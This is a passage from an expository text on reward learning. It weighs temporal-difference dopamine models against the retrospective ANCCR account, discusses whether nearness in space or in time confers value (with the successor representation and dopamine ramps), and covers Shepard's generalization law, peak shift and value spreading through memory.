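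In the juice example without traces, the error starts at the juice, then spreads to the kitchen on the second trial and the hallway on the third. Dopamine activity should therefore move gradually backwards from reward to signal as an animal learns, but this prediction proved harder to confirm. In most early recordings, the response disappeared at the reward and grew at the signal, without moving through the time in between. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift in mice, and argued that it mirrored how the error moves in machine learning.

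In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks of training to grow. This timing also fits poorly with a simple temporal-difference model, in which a single set of predictions controls both responses, so they should change together. The mice learned to lick in anticipation long before the odour response had finished growing.

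### Many discount factors at once

The textbook rule has one discount factor, but two 2025 *Nature* papers suggest that dopamine neurons use many. Paul Masset and colleagues recorded from mice in two tasks and found that different neurons discounted future reward at different rates. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to discount steeply in the other, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell rather than the task. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in the lower part of the striatum, a region that dopamine neurons supply, reflected longer time horizons than signals in its upper outer part.

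Neurons with different discount factors can together carry information that a single discount factor loses. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is one step away and a reward of 1.11 that is two steps away are both worth 0.9 now. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 0.5 and 0.28, so an animal with both kinds of neuron could tell them apart. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) begins with this limitation of the standard rule, which learns only an average. Sousa (2024) describes an alternative in which the neurons together learn how likely each combination of reward size and delay is. The evidence for this comes from a fairly small sample, with 43 neurons of confirmed type from six animals listed in the 2025 paper's supplement.

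A mixture of rates might also explain why people and animals are usually more sensitive to a short delay that starts now than to the same delay far in the future, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. A single γ can't produce this pattern, because each extra step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that an agent made up of many small learners, each with its own γ, discounts hyperbolically as a whole. For example, if one learner has γ = 0.9 and another has γ = 0.5, their average valuation falls by 30% over the first step but only by about 10% between the tenth and the eleventh, because by then the second learner adds almost nothing to the average.

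### Learning backwards from the reward

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco argues that dopamine is not a temporal-difference error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, start from the observation that an animal meets a great many cues and few rewards. Predicting what follows every cue is a lot of work. It is easier to wait for a reward and then search memory for what came before it. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"), works roughly as follows:

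1. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues came shortly before it.
2. It compares how often each cue precedes the reward with how often that would happen by chance.
3. It converts this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule: P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the animal treats the cue as a cause of the reward. The cue then becomes an event whose own causes are worth learning.

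In this model, dopamine marks the events whose causes the animal should look for. The difference between the backward and forward associations matters when a cue is common. Suppose the child always passes through the kitchen before getting juice, but only one kitchen visit in ten ends with juice. The backward association is 1, and the forward prediction is 1 × 1/10 = 0.1.

In simulations, ANCCR reproduces most of the classic results, including blocking, so those results don't distinguish between the two theories. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for the prediction-error account was strongest. They report that all eleven tests favoured ANCCR.

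In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sugar in the laboratory received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drop is the least predicted, so a prediction error should start high and then fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response did not grow because they were gradually finding out that sugar is good.

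Another experiment tested discounting. Mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone began, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone showed no significant change. It should have dropped if it reflected discounted value. ANCCR predicts little change because 9 seconds is still short compared with the long wait between trials.

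The tests most relevant to the juice example used a chain of two cues, in which the first predicted the second and the second predicted sugar. In the basic temporal-difference account, the second cue must gain value before it can pass any to the first, as the pouch does for the kitchen. Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine responses to both cues grew together at the start and separated only later. In some mice, they also suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. According to temporal-difference learning, these mice should have learned nothing without that error signal, but all of them learned the task and developed a positive response to the first cue.

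The first of those two results is weaker evidence than it seems. With long eligibility traces, all the states in the juice example gained value on the first trial, so a temporal-difference learner can also show both cues gaining value together, without value visibly moving backward from one to the other. Pan and colleagues had already made this argument in 2005 about recordings from rats. Traces don't explain the suppression experiment, though, because a trace needs a positive error to act on. If that result holds up, an early event can gain value without a dopamine signal from the event that links it to the reward.

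Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out every temporal-difference model. These models depend on how the animal divides time into states, and researchers can choose those states almost freely. The experiments provide evidence only against models that use the usual choices.

### Why more practice did not mean more learning

The laboratory's most surprising result is about how fast animals learn. Most models assume that an animal will learn more if cue and reward are paired more often in the same hour. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed shortly by sugar. They changed only the wait between trials and counted how many pairings each group needed before the mice began to lick in response to the tone.

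| Wait between trials | Pairings needed (mean) | Pairings × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice with ten times the wait needed about a tenth as many pairings of tone and reward, so every group learned after roughly an hour and a half of training. When trials came ten times as often, nine out of every ten rewards seem to have made no difference. This proportional rule failed when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern as learning. In a separate experiment with shocks, mice with three times the wait needed a third as many shocks.

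ANCCR explains this by the two ingredients of its Bayes' rule calculation. The animal updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, but keeps track of the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. The calculation makes sense only if both ingredients cover the same stretch of the past. For that, the amount learned per reward times the number of rewards per minute has to stay constant:

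learning per reward = constant × time between rewards

Longer waits between rewards also change other things that could affect learning, and Burke and colleagues tested the most likely ones. Mice with short waits but only six trials a day learned as slowly as other short-wait mice, so having fewer rewards per day does not explain the effect of longer waits. Leaving mice on this schedule in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning either. Adding other tones during long waits did not slow learning. Adding two servings of chocolate milk slowed it only a little, which suggests that the relevant interval is mostly the one between rewards of the same kind.

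A further test separated the time between rewards from the time between cues. When tones came 60 seconds apart and sugar followed only half of them, the mice needed 45 rewarded trials to learn, about half as many as when sugar followed every tone. Withholding some rewards had made the mice learn more from each one they received. This faster learning per reward did not mean stronger behaviour, however. Two of the ten mice never learned to lick at all, and the others ended up licking less than half as much as mice rewarded after every tone.

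Burke and colleagues fitted a temporal-difference model with many parameter settings, and none reproduced the pattern. When they built the scaling rule into the model by hand, it came closer but still needed more training time at longer waits. They also argue that the rule would be arbitrary in such a model, since it updates at every moment and gives no reason for learning to depend on the gap between rewards. The pattern seems to be the hardest of the laboratory's results for the standard theory to explain, partly because it is so regular. But the data on waiting times come from one laboratory and one kind of task, and the researchers who collected them also built the favoured model.

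### The reply from temporal-difference theorists

Qian, Uchida, Gershman and colleagues answered with a version of Rescorla's contingency experiment. Water followed an odour 75% of the time. They then added water on trials that had been blank, without warning for one group of mice and announced by a new odour for another. In both groups, ΔP for the original odour dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, and a backward measure of contingency was also the same in both.

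The two groups of mice nevertheless behaved differently. Those that got unannounced water licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it dropped sharply. In the other group, licking stayed the same and the dopamine response fell only a little. This difference is hard to explain if dopamine tracks contingency in either of these forms, and Qian and colleagues conclude that their results strongly violate ANCCR's predictions.

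Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting between trials. The error at the odour is the value just after it minus the value just before. Suppose the odour normally lifts a mouse's expectation from 0.1 to 0.7, giving an error of about 0.6. If water may also arrive without warning at any moment, the expectation before the odour might already be 0.4, so the error shrinks to 0.3. When another odour signals the extra water, the mouse still has to wait for an odour, so its expectation between trials rises much less.

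This works only if the model represents the wait between trials in the right way. Qian and colleagues compared four versions:

| What the model assumes about the wait | Result |
|---|---|
| The wait has no value | Wrongly predicts no change in either group |
| The mouse times the wait perfectly | Wrongly predicts a similar drop in both groups |
| The wait is one unchanging background | Right pattern, but only with implausibly steep discounting |
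| The mouse is unsure whether it is early or late in the wait | Fits with realistic discounting |

The most successful version is a belief-state model, in which the animal weights each possible state by how likely it thinks that state is. A sceptic could object that the researchers tried states until one fitted, which is the freedom that Jeong and colleagues complained about. Qian and colleagues partly met this objection by training small neural networks to predict water, giving them only the odours and rewards that the mice had received. The networks reproduced the dopamine results and developed states similar to the hand-built ones. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as reaffirming the prediction-error account.

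Other evidence is split. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate dopamine axons in place of natural rewards. They argue that the wiring between dopamine neurons and their targets computes something close to a temporal-difference error. But in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, rats received a separate cue for each of two foods, then received one of the foods without its cue. A causal-learning model explained their dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

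### Predictions that separate the two theories

Namboodiri's group returned to the argument in a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). After extinction, animals quickly relearn the link between a cue and its reward if the reward comes back. In ANCCR, this is because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives, and no rewards arrive during extinction. Giving rewards without the cue should therefore erase the memory.

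Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half of the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, and later relearned it within a few trials. Another group also heard tone A without sugar, but mixed with trials on which tone B still led to sugar. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did. Suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived on B trials prevented this erasure of what the mice had learned about A.

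Prediction-error theorists usually explain fast relearning by proposing that the animal assigns extinction to a separate hidden context, which leaves the old memory intact. At least one such model could explain the results from the first two groups. To test the idea more directly, Jeong and colleagues gave another group five days of A without sugar before the days of B with sugar. These animals had already stopped responding to A, so their memory of it should have been protected, but they still relearned slowly. Jeong and colleagues also simulated the first two groups with a neural network trained on prediction errors, an approach Qian and colleagues had used, but the network did not reproduce the animals' results.

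The main disagreements now look like this:

| Situation | Temporal-difference learning | ANCCR | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unpredicted sugar drops | Response starts high, falls slightly | Response grows | It grew |
| Course of learning about one cue | Response moves backwards in time, unless traces are long | Response grows at the cue | Amo and colleagues saw a shift; Jeong and colleagues did not |
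| Longer waits between rewards | No proportional change in usual versions | Learning per reward rises in proportion | Proportional up to 600 seconds |
| Extra rewards with their own cue | Small drop in response to the first cue | Large drop, as for uncued rewards | Small drop |
| Uncued rewards after extinction | Old memory survives, with hidden contexts | Old memory fades | Relearning was slow |

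Neither theory explains the whole column on the right. The evidence in the last row comes from a preprint by ANCCR's own developers, and the evidence in the row on cued rewards comes mainly from its critics. The two sides' best results are also for different measures, since Burke and colleagues measured how quickly animals learn, while Qian and colleagues measured the size of the dopamine response once mice had learned. It is possible both that dopamine resembles a prediction error in trained animals and that the time between rewards sets how much they learn from each one.

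When unannounced water was added in Qian's experiment, the mice licked less in the seconds after the original odour. The winning belief-state model doesn't explain this if licking measures value, because in that model the value of those seconds stays the same as long as the odour still predicts water 75% of the time. The prediction error at the odour did shrink, though, and *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues that the dopamine burst directly drives the response, in addition to its role in learning. If so, how eagerly an animal responds to a signal may partly reflect how surprising the signal was, and not just how much the animal has come to value it.

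## Does nearness in space confer value, or only nearness in time?

In the juice example, the child came to value the kitchen more than the hallway. The kitchen is closer to the juice in space, but she also has a shorter wait from there. In everyday experience, the two kinds of nearness almost always occur together like this, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

### Places that become attractive or frightening

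The standard test of whether a place has gained value is conditioned place preference. *Social Housing Conditions Modulate the Long-Lasting Increase in Cocaine Reward* describes a version with mice:

1. A mouse wanders between a black compartment and a white one for 15 minutes, while the experimenters record how long it spends in each. They exclude mice that already strongly prefer or avoid one of them.
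2. On training days, the mouse gets an injection of salt water and spends 30 minutes shut in one compartment. Four hours later it gets cocaine and goes straight into the other.
3. The mouse, now drug-free, again wanders for 15 minutes.

If the mouse spends more time in the cocaine compartment than it did at the start, the place has become attractive. *Transfer of Neuroplasticity from Nucleus Accumbens Core to Shell* describes a similar experiment with rats, in which the researchers randomly chose which compartment to pair with cocaine so that a slight liking for striped walls couldn't produce the result. The same procedure can reveal an aversion to a place. *Astroglial CB1 Cannabinoid Receptors Mediate CP 55,940-Induced Conditioned Place Aversion* reports such an aversion in mice, caused by a synthetic drug that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

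A rat learns to fear a place with even less training. An experimenter puts a rat in an unfamiliar box, gives it a shock through the floor after a few minutes, and returns it to the box the next day. The rat freezes, although no shock comes.

In both procedures, the animal is in the place when it gets the drug or the shock, so the results can't separate space from time. But changing the timing changes what the animal learns. Christopher Cunningham and colleagues (1997) gave mice alcohol either just before or just after putting them on a distinctive floor. The first group came to prefer the floor, and the second came to avoid it. Michael Fanselow found in the 1980s that rats shocked the moment they enter a box later show little fear of it. These rats were as close to the shock as any others, but apparently hadn't had time to take in their surroundings.

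### How the pull of a goal changes with distance

Clark Hull proposed in 1932 that an animal's responses become more strongly conditioned the closer they occur to the goal, in time or in space. He called this the goal gradient. It predicts that a rat in a maze will choose the shorter of two routes to food, speed up as it gets closer, and stop entering the dead ends near the food before it stops entering the ones near the start.

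Judson Brown measured the gradient directly in 1948. He put rats in harnesses attached to a device that recorded how hard they pulled. Some had learned to run down an alley to food, and he stopped them 30 or 170 centimetres from the end. Others had been shocked at that end, and he measured how hard they pulled away from it.

| Group | Pull at 30 cm | Pull at 170 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Very hungry rats, towards food | about 57 g | about 41 g |
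| Strongly shocked rats, away from the shock | about 200 g | about 2 g |

The pull towards food fell by about 28% over that distance, and the pull away from shock by about 99%. Neal Miller, who worked with Brown, inferred that avoidance generally weakens more steeply with distance than approach does. A rat that has received both food and shocks at the end of the alley should therefore set off towards the food, then retreat once it is close enough for fear to be stronger. If we join Brown's measurements with straight lines, the two pulls balance about 140 centimetres from the end, so the rat should hesitate there. Rats in Miller's experiments did stop partway. They went further if they were hungrier, and stopped sooner if the shocks had been stronger.

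Travel time doesn't easily explain this. If a rat discounts food and shock by the same factor for every step, whichever has the larger value at the end of the alley has the larger value everywhere, so the two values never cross. For them to cross, the rat would need to discount punishment more steeply than reward. Miller proposed instead that hunger stays with the rat wherever it is, while fear depends on the sight and smell of the dangerous place and fades as the surroundings become less like it. In that case, part of the effect of distance is an effect of similarity.

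Brown's measurements support the steeper slope only at two points in his alley. In 1960 Eliot Hearst trained monkeys to respond to a light both to get food and to avoid shock, then varied its brightness. The avoidance response carried over to a wider range of brightnesses than the food response did, the opposite of what Miller's rule would suggest.

### Distance as travel time

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume claimed that distance weakens desire and other passions, and that distance in time weakens them much more than distance in space. His example was a West India merchant who worries about events in Jamaica, although few people worry about accidents in the remote future. Hume's explanation was that we can perceive neighbouring places together, so the mind passes easily across space, whereas two moments never exist at once.

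Reinforcement learning gives a simpler reason. The temporal-difference rule has no term for spatial distance, so a distant reward is worth less only because it takes more steps to reach. On this view, the merchant cares about Jamaica because trouble there could cost him money within months.

A wall can make two places close in space but far apart in time. Suppose food worth 1 lies on one square of a floor, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a long wall runs along one side of that square.

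| Spot | Steps in a straight line | Steps by the shortest path | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the food, same side of the wall | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Across the open floor | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| Beside the food, other side of the wall | 1 | 20 | 0.12 |

The square behind the wall is as close to the food as a square can be, but it is worth about a fifth as much as a square five steps away in the open.

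An agent that learns each square's value separately will eventually get this right, but slowly. It would learn faster by assuming that neighbouring squares have similar values, which is usually true but can fail when a wall separates them. If the agent estimated the value of the square behind the wall by averaging its true value with that of the food's square, it would get 0.56. The next square on the real path to the food has a value of only about 0.14, so the agent would stay against the wall.

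In simulations, Gustafson and Daw (2011), in *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents that generalised by straight-line distance wrongly spread value through walls. They modelled their agents on two kinds of neuron that help rats keep track of location. Place cells fire when the rat is in one particular area, and grid cells fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. In simple layouts, the agents that used straight-line distance learned much faster than one that treated every square separately. But they overvalued spots on the far side of a wall and undervalued spots on the near side, and more training didn't correct this. In mazes with narrow passages, they did worse than the agent that didn't generalise at all. Measuring distance along paths fixed the problem.

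Those simulations show how a learner ought to represent space, but they don't explain how an animal could find out the path distances.

### Learning which places lead to which

One answer is the successor representation, in which nearness depends on how soon and how often an agent gets from one place to another. Peter Dayan developed the idea in two papers. In *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, a simulated agent wandered around a grid with a barrier and no reward, and learned to predict how often it would soon be in each other location. Two squares on opposite sides of the barrier were neighbours on the grid, but the agent rarely got from one to the other quickly, so they were far apart in its predictions. When a goal later appeared, the agent learned to reach it faster than an agent without these predictions. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993)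 stated the general principle that learning should carry over from one state to another to the extent that the states that follow them are similar.

The agent in effect keeps a table, M, with a row for each place it might start from and a column for each place it might reach. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, define each entry as the expected number of future visits, with later visits counting for less:

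M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ × I(sₜ = s′)]

I is 1 if the agent is at s′ at step t, and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn the entries by a version of the temporal-difference rule in which visits replace rewards. To value a place, it multiplies each entry in that place's row by the reward at the corresponding destination, R(s′), and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Suppose an agent behind the wall always walks straight to the food, where the trial ends. Its entry for the food's square is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and no other square holds a reward, so the spot is worth 0.12. If someone moves the food to a square only three steps along that path, the agent already has an entry of 0.73 for that square, so the spot's value rises to 0.73 at once. An agent that stored only values would have to relearn them.

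The table can still go out of date. If someone knocks a hole in the wall, the entries remain wrong until the agent has used the new route. The entries also depend on the agent's habits. After 2,000 rounds of rewarded practice, Dayan's agent took nearly the same route every time, and its predictions for places off that route had fallen towards zero. It had lost most of the knowledge of the layout that it had gained from wandering.

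Stachenfeld and colleagues argue that place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, hold something like this table. A place cell's firing area tends to stop at a barrier, and when researchers added barriers to a maze, cells near the blocked route changed more than distant ones. Those findings fit any code based on path distance. More specific evidence comes from rats that repeatedly run along a track in one direction. Their place cells come to fire earlier on the approach, as expected if the cells predict where the rat is going. The theory also predicts larger firing areas near a reward, but in one water maze the areas near the reward were about the same size as those elsewhere, so Stachenfeld and colleagues call their account incomplete.

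The same kind of map can form without physical space. In an experiment by Anna Schapiro and colleagues, which Stachenfeld and colleagues also modelled, people watched sequences of abstract pictures. Activity in the hippocampus became more similar for pictures that tended to be followed by the same pictures. The pictures had no locations, so only their order made some of them "near" each other.

### Dopamine on the way to a goal

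Evidence from rats running through mazes seems to favour distance. In *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) trained nine rats to run down a T-shaped maze and turn left or right, depending on a tone, for chocolate milk. Dopamine usually climbed gradually from the start of the run to the goal, a pattern now called a ramp. The researchers had expected short bursts at the tone and the milk.

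The dopamine ramp reached almost the same peak on slow runs as on fast ones, whereas a ramp that tracked time since the start should have ended higher on slow runs. When a rat paused midway, the level held steady or dipped slightly. In a longer maze, the ramp stretched to cover the extra distance and peaked at about the same height. Larger rewards produced larger ramps, and when the researchers swapped the large and small rewards, the larger ramps switched sides too.

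Howe and colleagues concluded that the dopamine signal reflects how close the rat is to its goal, relative to the length of the route. Their results are evidence against a signal that tracks the time since the run began, but a discounted value depends on the time remaining until the reward. A rat that pauses two metres from the milk still has two metres to run, so the data are also compatible with an estimate of remaining travel time.

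The ramp was hard to explain as a prediction error. In the juice example, once the child has learned the values, moving from the hallway to the kitchen gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. A well-trained rat on a familiar route should likewise have no prediction errors. Some researchers therefore proposed that ramping dopamine signals value itself.

Kim, Malik and colleagues tested this with mice in a virtual corridor (*A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, a 2019 preprint published in *Cell* in 2020). The scene moved past at a fixed speed and the mouse got water at the end. On some trials, they teleported the mouse forward, froze the scene or changed its speed, while recording activity in dopamine axons.

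| Change | Prediction if dopamine signals value | Prediction if it signals prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short jump to the same spot | Step up to the same level | Brief burst, larger for the long jump | Bursts peaking at 2.25 and 1.35 times the normal ramp |
| Scene freezes | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline |
| Scene moves twice as fast | Same peak | Higher peak | Higher peak |

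The results favour prediction error. A ramp can still appear if each step towards the goal raises value by more than the last. The ramp also requires the mouse's predictions to stay slightly wrong even after training, perhaps because the mouse is unsure of its position until it sees the next stretch of wall.

The frozen scene is the least conclusive test because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a mouse might have taken the freeze to mean that the trial was over. The result also differs from what Howe and colleagues saw when rats chose to pause. Kim and colleagues' model attaches value to locations, but the mice had learned those values at a single speed, so each location was a fixed time as well as a fixed distance from the water. The experiment is good evidence about what dopamine signals, but it can't show whether distance or time had set the values.

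Dopamine can ramp up without a journey. Kim and colleagues also produced ramps with a visual cue that showed a reward getting closer. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used an eight-second tone that led to sugar. Dopamine ramped up only if the tone changed steadily in pitch and the gap between trials was short, averaging about 8 seconds instead of 55. They then had mice run down a virtual corridor and again found ramps only when the gaps were short, even though the corridor's length stayed the same. Nearness in space was therefore not enough to produce a ramp. Floeder and colleagues, who belong to the laboratory that developed ANCCR, explain this by supposing that animals keep a shorter memory of past events when events come quickly. The effect of practice is less clear. The ramp grew steeper with learning in *Midbrain dopamine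 neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, but Floeder and colleagues cite navigation experiments in which it weakened with repetition.

A maze with many routes and changing rewards is a more natural test. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (Krausz, Comrie and colleagues, 2023) reports dopamine recordings from rats foraging in such a maze. Dopamine ramped up as the rats ran towards a reward, in proportion to the value of each location. The researchers used these signals to work out how the values changed after each outcome, and Berke (2023) describes two processes in the data. Value spread progressively backwards along the path the rat had just taken, as temporal-difference learning predicts. The rats also used their knowledge of the maze to infer new values for other places. A place could therefore gain value even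 if the rat had not just passed through it, provided the rat knew a way from there to the food.

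## When does value spread to similar things, and when does it spread too far?

The simulated agents that spread value between neighbouring squares learned quickly, but overvalued squares on the wrong side of a wall. Every agent that learns from experience faces a similar trade-off, because no situation recurs exactly, as Shepard (1987) pointed out in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. A sweet shop has different light and different customers each time a child visits, so if she learned only about the exact scene, she could never apply the lesson again. But if she treated all shops alike, she would also come to value shoe shops, which sell no sweets.

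An agent generalises when it applies a learned response or value to cases that never themselves brought a reward or punishment. How far it should generalise depends on which differences between cases matter, and it usually has to guess.

### Pigeons and coloured lights

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured this spread in 1956. They gave pigeons food for pecking at a disc lit with a single colour, such as the yellowish green of 550 nanometres. They rewarded only some of the pecks so that the birds would keep pecking for a while once the food stopped, then showed them a range of other colours without food. The pigeons pecked fastest at the trained colour. Guttman (1958), in *Experiments in Discrimination*, reported that the rate for other colours fell in proportion to their difference in wavelength from it. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient.

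The birds seem to have responded to colours they could distinguish from the trained one. If they had been mistaking one colour for another, the gradient should have been wider in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons find colours hard to tell apart, but Guttman and Kalish found much the same shape throughout.

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found similar patterns of generalization in animals as different as insects, fish and birds. But generalization gradients aren't always symmetrical. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach an object of a certain length responded more strongly to one twice as long than to the original.

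### Shepard's law

Wavelength is an awkward measure of similarity, because a change of 10 nanometres can be obvious in one part of the spectrum and barely visible in another. Roger Shepard's solution was to measure distance in a "psychological space". Researchers first find out how similar every pair of stimuli seems, from people's ratings or from how often they confuse the two. A computer then arranges the stimuli as points, with similar ones close together. In that space, Shepard found, generalisation falls roughly exponentially with distance:

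g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here g is the probability that a response learned for one stimulus carries over to another, d is the distance between them, and k sets how steeply g falls as d grows. Shepard's law concerns responses, but if value spreads the same way, we can work out what the child might expect from shops she has never entered. Suppose she values her usual sweet shop at 0.9 and k is 1.

| Shop | Distance | Expected value |
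|---|---|---|
| Her usual sweet shop | 0 | 0.90 |
| Another sweet shop | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A bakery | 1 | 0.33 |
| A shoe shop | 3 | 0.04 |

The distance between two things depends on how their features combine. People can judge some features separately, such as size and colour, and these differences add up, so differences of 3 and 4 make a distance of 7. Other features blend, such as the brightness and purity of a colour. Straight-line distance fits those better, and the same differences would then make a distance of 5.

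Shepard derived the shape of the curve from a guess an animal must make. Suppose a bird eats a red berry and finds it good. Some range of shades around that red is presumably good too, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. Suppose the range is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units wide, with every position that includes the first berry equally likely. A range of width w includes a second berry, at distance d, with probability 1 − d/w (or 0 if d is greater than w). For a berry 1 unit away, the three probabilities are 0, 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.42. For berries 2 and 3 units away, the averages are 0.17 and 0.08. The average falls steeply at first and then flattens, much like an exponential curve, because only the widest range can include the distant berries.

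Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain that the generalization gradient should move towards the true probabilities as an individual learns which other stimuli have the same consequence. If the bird eats ten good berries that are all nearly the same red, it becomes less plausible that good berries span a wide range of reds, since a wide range would probably have produced more variety.

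Most early evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as geometric shapes, speech sounds and Morse code signals. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* extended the law to the distance and direction of a landmark. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables, in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023). They asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have a made-up enzyme if another animal had it. They concluded that the law holds for natural images too, based on 390,819 of these judgments and 214,200 older similarity ratings.

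That is good evidence about beliefs, but less direct evidence about value, because someone can think that a house cat and a lion share an enzyme without feeling the same way about both. Even the enzyme judgments tracked similarity unevenly, correlating with similarity ratings at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables.

The exact shape of the curve is also in dispute. According to *A century of generalization*, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve often fits better than an exponential one when stimuli differ in kind rather than in intensity. An exponential curve has a sharp point at the trained stimulus, whereas a bell curve is rounded there. This difference matters when an animal learns about two similar stimuli with opposite outcomes.

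### Peak shift

In the late 1950s, Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 560. When he tested them on other wavelengths, they preferred 540 to 550, although pecking at 540 had never brought them food. Psychologists call this movement of the strongest response away from the unrewarded stimulus "peak shift". Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, note that the pigeons' response fell sharply at 530.

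Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in 1937, twenty years before the experiment. In his account, reward creates a gradient of attraction around one stimulus, and the absence of reward creates a gradient of inhibition around the other. The animal's response is the attraction minus the inhibition. The table uses a bell curve for each, with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres. The attraction curve peaks at 550 nanometres with a height of 100, and the inhibition curve peaks at 560 with a height of 80.

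| Wavelength (nm) | Attraction | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 14 | 2 | 11 |
| 530 | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| 540 | 80 | 33 | 47 |
| 550 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The light at 540 has 20 points less attraction than at 550 but also 31 points less inhibition, so the peak moves away from 550. With two exponential curves of equal width, the peak would stay at 550, because on the side away from 560 both curves would shrink by the same fraction with each step, and so would the difference between them. Shepard's law and peak shift are still compatible if, for instance, the bird sometimes misperceives a colour slightly, which would round off the curves' sharp points.

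Subtraction also predicts that the peak won't shift if an animal learns that the neighbours on both sides of the rewarded stimulus bring nothing, because the two inhibitory gradients should cancel out. *When time matters* (2026) cites an experiment of this kind with people that found no shift. But simple subtraction gets the height of the peak wrong. It can only lower the response, yet Hanson's birds pecked more at their new peak than birds trained on 550 alone pecked at 550. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, multiplying the two gradients fitted the ants' behaviour better than adding them.

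People often behave differently from pigeons. If they notice that the correct colour is the bluer one, they follow that rule and are most accurate for the bluest colours, even those very different from the training colours. Livesey and McLaren made the rule hard to find by using two very similar greens and mixing in an unrelated task. Their participants showed a peak shift early in the test, then moved to the rule-like pattern as they saw more colours. In the second experiment, the early shift depended on people failing to put the difference between the greens into words. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) brought the shift back by testing people with stimuli to which their rule applied only half the time. People seem to learn what a stimulus looks like alongside any rule, and to rely on appearance when the rule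 is little help.

These experiments tested sorting rather than preference, so they don't show that people come to like exaggerated versions of what has rewarded them. The case is stronger for animals. Ghirlanda and Enquist see no difference in principle between peak shift and an animal's preference for "supernormal" stimuli, such as an artificial egg larger than any real one.

### Value that spreads without resemblance

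Value can also pass between things that look nothing alike, if they are linked in memory. Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy tested this in 2012, in three stages:

1. People saw pairs of unrelated pictures, one after the other, with no money involved.
2. They then saw only the second picture of each pair. Some of these pictures led to a monetary reward and others didn't.
3. Finally, they chose between two of the first pictures, neither of which had ever led to money.

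People tended to choose the picture whose partner had brought money, and brain scans from the second stage suggested why. While people were learning that the second picture brought money, brain areas that respond to the first picture became active again, although it wasn't on the screen. The more this happened, the more strongly they later preferred the first picture.

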